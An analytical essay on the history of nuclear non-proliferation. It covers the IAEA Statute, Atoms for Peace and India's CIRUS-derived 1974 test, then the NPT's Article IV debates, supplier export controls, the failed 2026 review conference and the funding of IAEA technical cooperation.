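Eighty-one countries approved the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, in October 1956, and it came into force the following July. Under Article II, the agency must try to "accelerate and enlarge" atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance to further any military purpose. Article III authorises the agency to supply materials, encourage the training of scientists and run safeguards, and requires it to consider the needs of poorer countries.

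Article XII of the IAEA's Statute allows the agency to examine reactor designs, demand records, approve how a country reprocesses fuel and send in inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" that concern the nuclear material. If a country breaks its agreement, the Board of Governors (the IAEA's executive body) must report it to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off help and call on the country to return what it has received.

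These powers were strong on paper, but they applied only to help that came through the IAEA or to activities that governments had asked it to inspect. A country could join, vote and sit on the Board without ever admitting an inspector. According to Fischer, membership legally obliged a country only to pay a share of the IAEA's costs.

India did much to limit the IAEA's powers further. The draft would have let the agency take custody of any plutonium a country had separated beyond the needs of its reactors. India's chief negotiator, Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran its nuclear programme, objected that this would put recipients at the mercy of "23 gentlemen in Vienna". Under the final text, a country can get the plutonium back promptly when it needs it for peaceful use under inspection. Bhabha also argued that a country that accepted help even once would never be free of inspectors, because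 safeguards would follow the material from one generation to the next. India opposed safeguards on natural uranium as well, which it intended to use in a reactor it was then getting from Canada.

Thailand made the most useful addition, apparently at American prompting. It proposed that any state could ask the IAEA to inspect any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government asking to be inspected. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the NPT.

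### Why the bank barely functioned

The Statute provides for a bank, but a very weak one. Governments decide how much fissile material to offer, and they may keep it in their own stores until someone asks for it. Such a deposit does nothing to stop the depositor from using the material in bombs. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to match whatever others gave by July 1960. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms and Britain 20, so matching them would have added 70 kilograms to the American pledge. At the time, American plants were producing tens of tonnes of highly enriched uranium a year.

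Apart from minute quantities, none of the pledged material ever went to the IAEA in Vienna. The Statute defines "staff" to include guards, but the agency never recruited any because it had no stockpile to guard. Demand was also weak. Nuclear power did not become a practical source of electricity until the 1960s, although Eisenhower had said the capability to produce it was already "here today". Countries that did want a reactor found it simpler, and no more expensive, to buy from the manufacturer. Mexico and Yugoslavia later bought power reactors through the IAEA, but Fischer thinks they did so mainly to avoid being seen to buy from a superpower.

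The United States was responsible, as much as any country, for the bank going unused. Many members of Congress wanted to choose who got American uranium, and bilateral agreements let them keep it from governments they distrusted. The IAEA would have had to consider requests from any member, including Soviet allies. Sterling Cole, the former American congressman who was the IAEA's first Director General, complained without success that Washington's bilateral deals were undercutting the agency it had created. The IAEA did not receive uranium for a fuel bank of its own until 2019, and that bank had a different purpose.

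Under Eisenhower's offer, the nuclear powers would have given up bomb material to the bank. The bank failed, so after 1954 the suppliers kept their arsenals and handed out technology, and only the recipients took on restrictions.

### What the suppliers sent

Under the bilateral agreements, the United States helped put research reactors in more than two dozen countries. These small reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes, and most make too little plutonium to matter much for a bomb. Their fuel could be more dangerous. Designers wanted highly enriched uranium to get more neutrons out of a small core, and the United States came to supply it at weapon-grade levels. The fuel for South Africa's SAFARI reactor was 90 percent enriched. According to Fischer, the Soviet Union supplied only low-enriched uranium in these years.

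In all, the United States exported roughly 17.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, or several hundred significant quantities, most of it to western Europe. In 1978 it started a programme to convert reactors to uranium enriched below 20 percent, and in 1996 it offered to take back about 5.2 tonnes of what it had exported. Reactors had by then used up some of the rest. Participation was voluntary, and in 2004 the programme looked likely to recover only about half of its target. Governments could return uranium in this way, but not the training they had received.

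The United States also trained thousands of foreign scientists and engineers, including about 1,100 Indians between 1955 and 1974. How much such training helps a weapons programme is disputed. *Safeguarding Nuclear Expertise* (Moody, 1997) argues that governments have concentrated too much on controlling nuclear material. It cites the physicist Hans Bethe and two colleagues, who thought that even a crude bomb would need at least six people highly skilled in different fields. But it also describes how Iraq's senior engineers, trained in the West and the Soviet Union, lacked the practical experience to build a weapon even though they knew the theory, so Iraq had to recruit foreigners.

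### India, from CIRUS to the 1974 test

India is the clearest case of a recipient using peaceful nuclear aid to make a bomb. In 1955 Canada agreed to provide a research reactor based on one of its own at Chalk River, Ontario. In 1956 the United States agreed to provide the heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. The reactor was called CIRUS, a name that combined Canada, India and the United States. According to the Nuclear Museum, it started up in July 1960.

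The design suited a bomb programme in two ways. CIRUS ran on natural uranium rather than enriched fuel, so India could keep it running with its own uranium even if its suppliers cut it off. It was also large for a research reactor. At 40 megawatts of heat, it could make about 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. India still had to separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and in 1964 it finished a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, where CIRUS also stood.

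In return India promised to use what it received for peaceful purposes, but nobody defined "peaceful". According to a US diplomatic cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), the American heavy water was for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The IAEA did not inspect CIRUS, and the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the reactor's safeguards as lax. The IAEA did not yet exist in 1956, so Canada could not have called in its inspectors straight away, but it could have required India to admit them later as a condition of the gift.

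India lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964. By 1968 Canadian officials had learned that India might be developing a nuclear device. In November 1970 the United States told India that using the plutonium even for a "peaceful" nuclear explosion would be incompatible with their agreements. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons, but they claimed wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, which draws on declassified documents. The National Security Archive makes clear that this scope included explosives.

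The argument was more plausible at the time than it sounds now. The United States and the Soviet Union were both experimenting with nuclear explosions for digging and mining, and developing countries had asked during the NPT negotiations for a share in any benefits, although a nuclear device made for these purposes is also a bomb, or very nearly one.

According to Schneider's cable, Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board judged in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap. That September Prime Minister Indira Gandhi authorised work on a device. Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* recounts that a team of about 75 scientists and engineers designed it, using plutonium from CIRUS and an implosion design similar to that of the Nagasaki bomb. They exploded it in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974.

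India said it had broken no agreement, but Canada disagreed. The wording of the promise leaves some room for India's interpretation, but India had known for more than three years that the Americans rejected that interpretation. In 2006 the arms control expert Joseph Cirincione wrote, in a report covered by Dawn, that India by then admitted it had tested a weapon design.

The immediate punishment was mild. At the IAEA's Board in June 1974, every governor who spoke, apart from India's, expressed concern, but nobody proposed condemning the test. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India by 1976. According to an official US paper held by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, Canada also made a point of saying publicly that the heavy water had been American. The larger reaction was against nuclear exports in general, which the main suppliers soon agreed to restrict. Neither Canada nor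 the United States could repossess the CIRUS reactor, which India ran until 2010.

It seems a fair guess that Canada's gift of the CIRUS reactor saved India several years in getting a bomb. India had able physicists, its own uranium and, after 1964, a strong reason to want a bomb, so it would probably have got one eventually without CIRUS. But a test in 1974 is hard to imagine without the reactor. The next large reactor of this kind, Dhruva, which India designed and built itself, did not start until 1985. That date overstates how long India would have taken without CIRUS, because it had less reason to hurry with CIRUS already running.

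By the model set out earlier, almost everything about this arrangement was wrong. India ran little risk of being caught before the test, because there were no IAEA inspectors. It had little to lose, because it already had the reactor. And the technology was close to ideal for the forbidden use.

### Iran, and the recipients that never sought a bomb

Iran signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1957, when the Shah was an American ally. In the 1960s the United States supplied a research reactor in Tehran and weapon-grade uranium to fuel it. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (Fuhrmann, 2008) uses this as an example of legitimate help that might later contribute to a weapons programme.

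The direct contribution was small. The Tehran reactor has an eighth of the power of CIRUS and has been under IAEA safeguards since it opened in 1967. Iran's centrifuge designs came from a Pakistani smuggling network. But Iranian scientists used the reactor in plutonium experiments that they did not declare to the IAEA at the time, and in 2010 Iran said it was enriching uranium to 20 percent because it needed to refuel the reactor. That need arose partly because the United States had stopped supplying fuel after the 1979 revolution.

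Most recipients caused no such trouble. Denmark, Greece, Portugal, Thailand, the Philippines and Colombia all got research reactors with American help, and none of them ever tried to build a bomb. Hardly any of them had a reason to want one, so this is weak evidence that the bargain worked. It does show that a reactor doesn't by itself lead a government to seek weapons. Whether nuclear help makes that more likely on average is a statistical question that researchers did not test properly until much later.

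### Did the programme establish inspection?

Critics have attacked Atoms for Peace for sixty years. The British writer Leonard Beaton said in 1966 that only a social psychologist could explain why the owners of nuclear weapons would spread the industry needed to make them. Moody calls the programme mismanaged. Its defenders reply that the technology was going to spread anyway, and that the United States used its brief lead to make inspection a normal condition of receiving it. Fischer makes this case well, but he is hardly neutral, since he helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute and then worked at the agency for more than twenty years.

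The first part of the defence is about half right. The United States could not have kept nuclear technology to itself in the long run, since Britain and the Soviet Union had already built bombs without its consent, and Canada, France and Norway could all build reactors. But whether a country gets a plutonium reactor in 1960 or in 1975 matters a lot, and competition among suppliers meant that countries got them sooner. The United States prompted some of that competition, since the Soviet Union started offering reactors only after Eisenhower's speech.

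The stronger argument for Atoms for Peace is that it led governments to accept inspection. Before the 1950s no government had let foreign officials check its nuclear plants, and the Soviet Union had rejected the idea in every form the United States would accept. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, dozens of governments agreed to inspection in order to get reactors and fuel. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, adopted inspection rules worded almost identically to the IAEA's. In the 1960s the United States began handing over inspections of its customers to the IAEA. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970, the IAEA already had inspectors and a legal text, and it needed less than a year to agree on a standard safeguards agreement for the treaty.

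The problem with this defence is timing. The IAEA's Board held 25 meetings on whether to hire the first staff for its safeguards division. The agency's first inspection job came in 1959, when Canada sold Japan three tonnes of natural uranium. Canada had already given India an entire reactor, CIRUS, without IAEA inspection. The first rules for inspecting research reactors followed in 1961. CIRUS was small enough to be covered, but it had started up the year before. The Soviet Union opposed IAEA safeguards until 1963, and the United States weakened them by agreeing in 1958 that Euratom could inspect its own members in place of the IAEA.

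Fischer attributes much of the change after 1963 to the Cuban missile crisis and to the French and Chinese bombs, which gave Washington and Moscow a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Atoms for Peace deserves credit for supplying the institution they then used, the IAEA, and for getting many governments used to inspectors, but the inspectors came years after the first reactors.

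Inspections also took place mostly in countries that had no interest in a bomb. Their governments lost little by accepting inspection, while those that wanted to keep the option open looked for a supplier that would not insist on it. Israel allowed inspection of the small research reactor at Soreq that it got from the United States. For its weapons programme it used a much larger reactor at Dimona, which France had agreed to supply, along with reprocessing technology, after the Suez crisis of 1956.

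## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise and the controls on supply, from 1968

Under Atoms for Peace, each supplier negotiated separately with each recipient, so a country that disliked the terms could try another supplier. The NPT put most of the world under common rules. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it together at a disarmament committee in Geneva. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970.

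The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only by giving up nuclear weapons.

### What the articles require

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Non-weapon states | Never make or acquire nuclear explosives, or seek help in making them | From joining | The IAEA, indirectly |
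| III | Non-weapon states | Accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use | Agreement in force within 18 months of starting talks | The IAEA |
| III | All members, as exporters | Sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-weapon states only under safeguards | From joining | Nobody in particular |
| IV | All members | Facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" for peaceful uses | None | Nobody |
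| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | "At an early date" | Nobody |

The negotiators of Article II argued about when the manufacture of a weapon begins. According to Moody, they settled on allowing early and intermediate steps that serve civil purposes. A member can therefore legally own an enrichment plant, even one that could make bomb material within weeks. Moody also points out that the IAEA has no duty to verify that a member has not received help with a bomb.

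Article III treats members and non-members differently. A non-weapon state that joins has to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection, known as full-scope safeguards. But a member selling a reactor to a country outside the treaty only has to make sure that the IAEA inspects that reactor and its fuel. The buyer can run a separate, secret plant without putting the seller in breach.

Article VI applies to every party to the treaty but matters mostly for the five weapon states. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that these states must hold disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion, but the article sets no deadline.

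### How Article IV got its wording

The two superpowers put forward identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967. The drafts already gave members a right to develop peaceful nuclear energy and to take part in exchanging information about it, but they required almost nothing of suppliers.

The countries that would be giving up the bomb wanted more. West Germany, Italy and Japan had nuclear industries and feared inspectors would hamper them or leak their secrets to competitors. President Johnson tried to reassure them in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to IAEA inspection as well. Developing countries mainly wanted help with nuclear development. Mexico proposed in September 1967 that members able to provide such help should have a duty to do so. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had gone further and suggested that the nuclear powers regularly hand over an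 agreed quantity of fissile material for peaceful use.

The superpowers accepted a softer version of Mexico's proposal and ignored Fanfani's. When the UN General Assembly debated the treaty in the spring of 1968, developing countries got equipment and materials added to its provision on exchange, which had covered only information. They also got a reference to the needs of "the developing areas of the world".

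The final Article IV has two paragraphs. The first says that nothing in the treaty affects members' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, without discrimination and "in conformity with Articles I and II". Article I forbids the weapon states to help anyone else get a bomb. The second paragraph commits all members to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and commits those "in a position to do so" to help develop such uses in other countries.

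This obligation is real but weak. A supplier that refused all nuclear trade with a law-abiding member for no reason could hardly claim to be facilitating exchange. But a supplier can still refuse a particular sale, charge the full price or offer a different reactor. The word "possible" leaves room for judgements about cost and risk, and each government decides for itself whether it is in a position to help.

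The suppliers' reasons for resisting anything firmer are easy to guess. Private companies owned much of the Western technology, and Congress controlled American money and uranium. Nobody knew in 1968 how many countries would want reactors or what they would cost, so a fixed amount could have exposed the suppliers to claims from dozens of governments. Enforcement would have required a body that could rule against a superpower, which had been one of the main points of disagreement in 1946.

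A more precise promise might not have been worth more. Article V promises non-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, and specifies that the charge will be as low as possible and exclude the cost of research and development. No country ever received such an explosion, because the idea turned out to be impractical.

### Payment or right?

Many developing countries regard help with peaceful nuclear technology as part of what they were promised for giving up the bomb. They accepted inspection and permanent second-class status, and in their view the suppliers owe them technology and disarmament in return. They therefore see export controls against a member in good standing as a breach of that obligation. According to a United Nations record from August 2024, Indonesia, speaking for the treaty's Non-Aligned members, described limits on nuclear exports to developing countries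 as inconsistent with the treaty.

The main suppliers tend to read Article IV as protecting a right that states already had, but only while those states keep their other promises. On this reading, a country that hides nuclear material from inspectors can't demand more of it. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (Vienna Group of Ten, 2024), a working paper from a group that now has eleven mostly Western members, likewise treats full implementation of the treaty as the basis for peaceful nuclear exchange.

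The two sides have also fought over which obligations a country must meet to have the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty's original text on that right mentions only Articles I and II, which are about weapons. In 1995, members agreed on a declaration that added Article III, on safeguards. The agenda for the 2026 review conference went back to "in conformity with articles I and II" (reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Japan reminded the conference that earlier agreed texts had tied peaceful uses to the treaty's other duties (United Nations, 2026). The difference matters for a country like Iran, which inspectors have caught breaking safeguards rules but which denies ever having sought a bomb.

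Enrichment is the hardest case. Iran has long argued that an inalienable right to nuclear energy must include the right to make one's own fuel. American officials have often replied that the treaty grants no right to enrich. The treaty does not mention enrichment, and Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all enriched uranium as members without nuclear weapons. So it is difficult to argue that the treaty forbids enrichment under safeguards, but nothing in it obliges any country to sell another an enrichment plant.

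The article's wording seems to support the suppliers, since it makes the right conditional and doesn't specify the help. But the recipients got the article strengthened because they thought they were giving something up, which supports their view that the help is owed in return. Even if it is, nobody ever agreed how much, so a recipient can complain that it has received too little but can hardly prove it.

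### The suppliers draw back

The treaty did not list the equipment that should trigger safeguards. A group of exporters called the Zangger Committee published such a list in 1974, the year of India's test. France, one of the most willing sellers of sensitive technology, did not belong to the committee because it had not joined the NPT. It was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

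The United States brought seven suppliers together in London in 1975, including France and the Soviet Union. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 the IAEA published their guidelines. Buyers had to accept safeguards on what they bought, guard it against theft, get consent before re-exporting sensitive items, and promise not to use it in *any* nuclear explosive. That last condition ruled out the excuse India had used, that its explosion was peaceful. The suppliers promised only to "exercise restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants.

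Each government applies the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export laws. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. Helped by strong American pressure, the guidelines still had some effect. South Korea gave up its reprocessing purchase in 1976, and France abandoned the Pakistani contract in 1978. West Germany went ahead with its deal with Brazil, though only one of the eight planned reactors has started up.

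Congress went further than the group in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed in March 1978. To buy American reactors or fuel, non-weapon states now had to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all their nuclear plants. The Act required the government to seek a veto over the reprocessing of American-supplied fuel. It also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements on the new terms, even with customers who had already built their reactors.

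Other suppliers were slow to follow. Moody counts fewer than ten countries that had made full-scope safeguards a condition of sale by 1990. The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on the condition in April 1992, after inspectors had found that Iraq, an NPT member, was running a secret bomb programme. For more than twenty years, a country could stay out of the treaty, keep its secret plants and still buy reactors from several treaty members.

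In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have a working full-scale plant. Several members disliked a permanent division between countries that could make fuel and those that could not. In 2011 the group settled instead on criteria for sales, including that the buyer belong to the NPT and comply with its safeguards agreement.

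The restraint is easy to defend on arms control grounds because it keeps customers dependent on imported fuel. But the suppliers made these changes on their own, partly after recipients had signed, which gave every customer a reason to doubt the next promise.

### Recipients look for guarantees

Rich countries shared these doubts. In 1974 the United States, which enriched most of the uranium used in Western reactors, stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked. In 1977 Canada cut off uranium to the European Community and Japan, both close allies, until they accepted stricter terms.

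India had the clearest grievance. The United States had built two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and agreed in 1963 to supply their fuel for thirty years, but the 1978 Act demanded full-scope safeguards, which India refused. In 1980 the Senate voted 48 to 46 to uphold a further shipment that President Carter had approved, and in 1982 France took over the supply. The threat to cut India off hurt the United States' reputation as a supplier somewhat and did India fairly little harm, since another seller was available.

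Recipients took the argument to the IAEA. In 1980 its Board set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply, open to every member of the agency, to find ways to make nuclear supply more predictable while preventing proliferation. Recipients wanted suppliers to commit not to change contract conditions unilaterally, but suppliers wanted agreement on non-proliferation conditions before they guaranteed anything. The committee included India, Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan, which were all outside the NPT and would not accept full-scope safeguards.

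The delegates made some progress on lesser matters, such as how to revise agreements and what to do in an emergency. They never agreed on the principles, and the committee stopped meeting in 1987. A UN conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation failed over much the same question that year.

By then the quarrel had become less urgent, because utilities had cancelled many reactors, uranium was cheap, and most countries that wanted fuel could buy it. Governments that suppliers distrusted would have benefited most from a guarantee of fuel, but suppliers were least willing to give them one.

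Some governments built their own plants. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and cited the loss of American supplies as a reason. That may have been partly a pretext, because the military government had other uses in mind for nuclear independence, and Brazil was developing centrifuges at the same time. Still, cutting off supplies tends to give people who want a national plant their best argument. The IAEA responded to this problem late and on a small scale, opening a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2019. The bank holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for one large reactor, and members can draw on it if their supply fails for political reasons.

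### Benefits without membership

Developing countries pointed out at the treaty's first review conference in 1975 that if peaceful help is the reward for joining, countries that stay out should get less. Suppliers were nevertheless helping countries that had not joined. West Germany was selling to Brazil and Argentina, the Soviet Union sold India heavy water, and France agreed in 1976 to build two power reactors in South Africa. These buyers often got the same equipment as members while accepting much less inspection.

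The suppliers seemed to concede the point in 1995, when members had to decide whether to extend the treaty. The members made it permanent and agreed that those without nuclear weapons should get preferential treatment in peaceful uses, and that new supply contracts should require full-scope safeguards.

Thirteen years later, on 6 September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the full-scope condition. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected, and gave way only after heavy American lobbying. President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had announced in 2005 that they would seek full civil nuclear cooperation. India had agreed to separate its civil and military plants and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent IAEA safeguards. It had also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology.

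India did not have to sign the NPT, give up any weapons or stop making material for new ones. The other eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors. The suppliers agreed only to meet and discuss another test if it happened, not to end the trade automatically.

The exemption's defenders had a reasonable case. India could join the NPT only by disarming, which it was never going to do with China and Pakistan next door, so insisting on membership would have achieved nothing. Inspectors gained access to more of India's reactors. India also had a better record on nuclear exports than several members of the treaty.

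I think the objections are stronger as far as the bargain is concerned. India had been running its reactors at roughly half their capacity for lack of uranium, and imports let it keep more of its own uranium for military use if it wished. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa had opened every plant to inspection and joined the NPT in the 1990s. India got most of the same trade in return for fewer concessions, because it was a large market and a useful counterweight to China. The precedent was also awkward. Pakistan asked for similar treatment, and China went on selling it reactors, citing an agreement that predated China's membership of the suppliers' group.

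India, Pakistan and Israel still have not signed the treaty (L'Orient Today, 2026). The resentment extends to all three. At the 2022 review conference, one delegate in the committee on peaceful uses demanded that members prevent any transfer of nuclear technology to Israel, according to a United Nations record.

### Why states joined and stayed

*Recommitting to the NPT* (Hallberg, Al-Shahristani and Neuneck, 2026) credits the treaty with significantly constraining the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century. That is probably right, but it does not show how much the offer of peaceful help contributed.

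Security guarantees and pressure best explain the choices of the countries that could have built a bomb. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build one and had American protection, and both waited until the mid-1970s to ratify the treaty. South Korea ratified in 1975 under American pressure, while its government was exploring how to build a weapon. When it tried to buy the French reprocessing plant, American officials warned that it was risking both the alliance and the loans for its next power reactor. Civil nuclear help mattered there because the United States could withdraw it, but its effect can't be separated from that of the threat to the alliance.

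The effect of norms is harder to measure. Sweden, which belonged to no alliance and had studied a bomb for years, ratified the treaty in January 1970. Swedish opinion had turned against the weapon, which suggests that norms mattered, but so did the cost of the bomb and a quiet expectation that the United States would help Sweden in a war.

Peaceful benefits clearly influenced a few decisions to join. Egypt signed in 1968 but did not ratify until 1981, and it ratified largely because it wanted to buy Western reactors. A Russian company did not start building Egypt's first power reactor until 2022. North Korea joined in 1985 when the Soviet Union promised it power reactors. The reactors never arrived, and North Korea went on to make plutonium for bombs. In terms of the earlier model, the promise was enough to make North Korea join but could not make it comply. North Korea is the only member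 to have announced its withdrawal.

Most members had much less at stake, since only about two dozen of the non-weapon states run nuclear power plants. Many may have signed to maintain good relations, or because their neighbours had.

Changes in supply policy offer a rough test of whether exclusive access to technology was the treaty's main attraction. If it was, countries should have rushed to join after 1992, when suppliers began to insist on full-scope safeguards, and members should have been tempted to leave after 2008, when India got the technology without joining. Argentina, Chile and Brazil did join in the 1990s, but the Cold War had ended and Argentina and Brazil had already settled their nuclear rivalry, so it's hard to give the new rule much credit. After 2008 members complained, but none left. I suspect that peaceful benefits made the treaty easier to sell at home and decided a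 handful of cases, but that security mattered more in the important ones.

### The 2026 review conference

Members review the treaty about every five years, and peaceful uses have usually been the easiest subject. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Why the Promise of Pillar 3 is on Shaky Ground* reports that constructive talks on wider access counted as the "quiet success" of the 2022 conference. It summarises a commentary by Sanaa Alvira, who expected the 2026 conference to be harder because attacks on nuclear facilities had damaged the suppliers' credibility. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian facilities under IAEA safeguards.

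The committee on peaceful uses produced only a procedural result, Elbahtimy reports in *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, then tried to save an overall agreement by shortening the text. One revision cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45, by Elbahtimy's count in *One Day To Go* (2026). The last draft kept a section on peaceful uses and some general language about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

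On 22 May Viet decided not to put the draft to the conference, which became the third in a row to end without an agreed text. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. Disagreement over peaceful uses was not the main obstacle.

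The old argument about Article IV underlay the dispute. The American delegate said Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose and had denied inspectors access, so in the American view it could hardly claim the protection due to a peaceful programme. Iran and its supporters saw two nuclear-armed states bombing plants that a non-weapon state had opened to inspection. Other recipients of nuclear technology can accept most of the American complaint and still wonder whether inspection would protect them from attack.

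After the conference failed, the existing obligations stayed in force, but the members added no new ones on peaceful uses. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still listed peaceful uses among the subjects that divide them. The members will hold their next review conference in 2031.

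## IAEA technical cooperation, its money, projects and results

Article IV of the NPT does not specify who should help whom, or how much. The closest thing to a permanent arrangement for such help is the IAEA's technical cooperation (TC) programme, which gives member states equipment, training and expert advice for peaceful uses of nuclear technology. It is older than the treaty and is based on the agency's Statute. Unlike most of what suppliers have promised, it has a budget, a list of projects and auditors.

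IAEA technical cooperation (TC) money typically pays for a cancer treatment machine, a laboratory that tests food for pesticide residues, or a few months abroad for a hydrologist learning to date groundwater with isotopes. Very little of it goes to work related to reactors.

### How a project gets made

The IAEA's technical cooperation (TC) programme runs in two-year cycles. In February 2026 the IAEA opened preparations for 2028–2029 and asked governments to submit requests by 31 May, so a health ministry that wants its country's first radiotherapy unit has to ask about nineteen months before the cycle begins. A national liaison officer gathers proposals from ministries, hospitals and universities and sends the IAEA the ones the government supports. The IAEA advises each government to plan on roughly what it got from the TC fund last time, less whatever its unfinished projects will use up.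 A country that got little last time therefore starts from a low figure unless it finds a donor.

The proposal then has to meet the central criterion in the IAEA's *TC Programme Quality Criteria* (2020). The project must address a real need in an area where the country already has a national programme with strong government support. It must also either produce a "tangible socio-economic benefit" where nuclear technology has an advantage over the alternatives, or help build the conditions for using nuclear technology, such as safety rules. A radiotherapy project passes fairly easily if the government has a cancer plan and intends to pay the doctors. Applicants who want to study well water with isotopes have to explain why ordinary chemistry would not be enough.

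According to the IAEA's *TC Programme Reference Desk*, the agency's staff review every proposal for technical feasibility and for safety, security or safeguards problems. They also help the ministry turn its request into a plan with a budget and indicators. A country new to radiotherapy would usually need a radiation protection law, a regulator and a shielded bunker before any machine arrived. The whole programme then goes to a committee of the Board of Governors and to the full Board, normally in the November before the cycle starts. The Board very rarely rejects an individual project.

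The IAEA usually buys equipment, sends experts to help install it, and pays for doctors and physicists to train abroad, rather than giving cash. The recipient government provides the building and staff and pays a charge of 5 percent of the cost of its national projects, though the least developed countries are exempt. Delays are common. In June 2026 the G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, complained to the Board that some states hold up or refuse equipment and deny visas to trainees. The IAEA put the programme's implementation rate at 86 percent in 2024.

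When the project ends, the ministry's team reports on what the project achieved. The IAEA's internal oversight office evaluates some technical cooperation projects, but for most, the main evidence of success comes from the people who ran them.

### Where the money comes from

Most of the money comes through the Technical Cooperation Fund. Every year the IAEA's members set a target and ask each country for a share based largely on its national income, but payment is voluntary. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) gives a target of €96 million and payments of €91.2 million, or 95 percent. Of 177 members, 111 paid their full share, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. Most of the 50 were poor or very small, but they also included Spain, Chile and New Zealand.

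The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) gives the fund's target for 2025 as €98 million. The G-77 and China reported that members paid 99.6 percent of it, but they were unhappy that the programme's total new resources had fallen.

The fall included extra-budgetary gifts, which donors give on top of the fund and usually direct to projects they like. In 2024 gifts came to €34.1 million, a quarter of the €135.4 million available. They can greatly change a country's share. The fund spent €294,000 on national projects in Malawi that year and gifts added another €5 million, which made Malawi the largest national recipient in the world. Its neighbour Zambia got €429,000 from both sources together. Malawi was one of the first countries in Rays of Hope, the IAEA's cancer initiative, and donors like to fund cancer care.

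Some projects get neither, because the Board approves more projects than the fund can pay for. The programme documents mark the extra projects with a footnote. These projects are technically sound but have to wait for a donor, and some never find one, so a government can have the IAEA's approval and receive nothing. In the earlier model, *p*, the chance of delivery, is low for these projects even though no supplier has broken a promise.

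TC spent €137.3 million in 2024, slightly more than it took in because some money carries over between years:

| Field | Spending, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health and nutrition | €41.6 million | 30% |
| Food and agriculture | €28.2 million | 21% |
| Nuclear knowledge and its management | €22.6 million | 16% |
| Safety and security | €20.6 million | 15% |
| Water and the environment | €9.7 million | 7% |
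| Industrial uses and radiation technology | €7.4 million | 5% |
| Energy | €7.3 million | 5% |

More than half of the spending on nuclear knowledge was interregional or miscellaneous. The EU (2026) told the Board that health, food and safety were the largest fields in 2025.

Despite Eisenhower's hopes for electricity, only about 5% of TC funding now goes to energy, and it pays for planning and training. TC could not afford to build power stations. Russia contracted to build two large reactors at Rooppur in Bangladesh for about $12.65 billion, while TC's entire income over the ten years to 2024 was €1.1 billion, roughly a fifth of the price of one of them. A government that joined the NPT hoping for a power station therefore has to get it from a vendor, on the vendor's terms.

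The IAEA spends roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, so its spending on inspection and on technical cooperation (TC) is closer than one might expect. But members are legally required to fund inspection, and not TC projects. Recipients have complained about this for decades, and the G-77 and China still ask for TC money that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". The complaint has some merit, although the regular budget also pays the staff who run TC.

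Spending has grown slowly. In 2010 TC disbursed $114 million on 890 active projects, an average of $128,000 each. In 2024 it disbursed about 30 percent more in nominal dollars, which is less than US inflation over the same years.

### American money in 2025 and 2026

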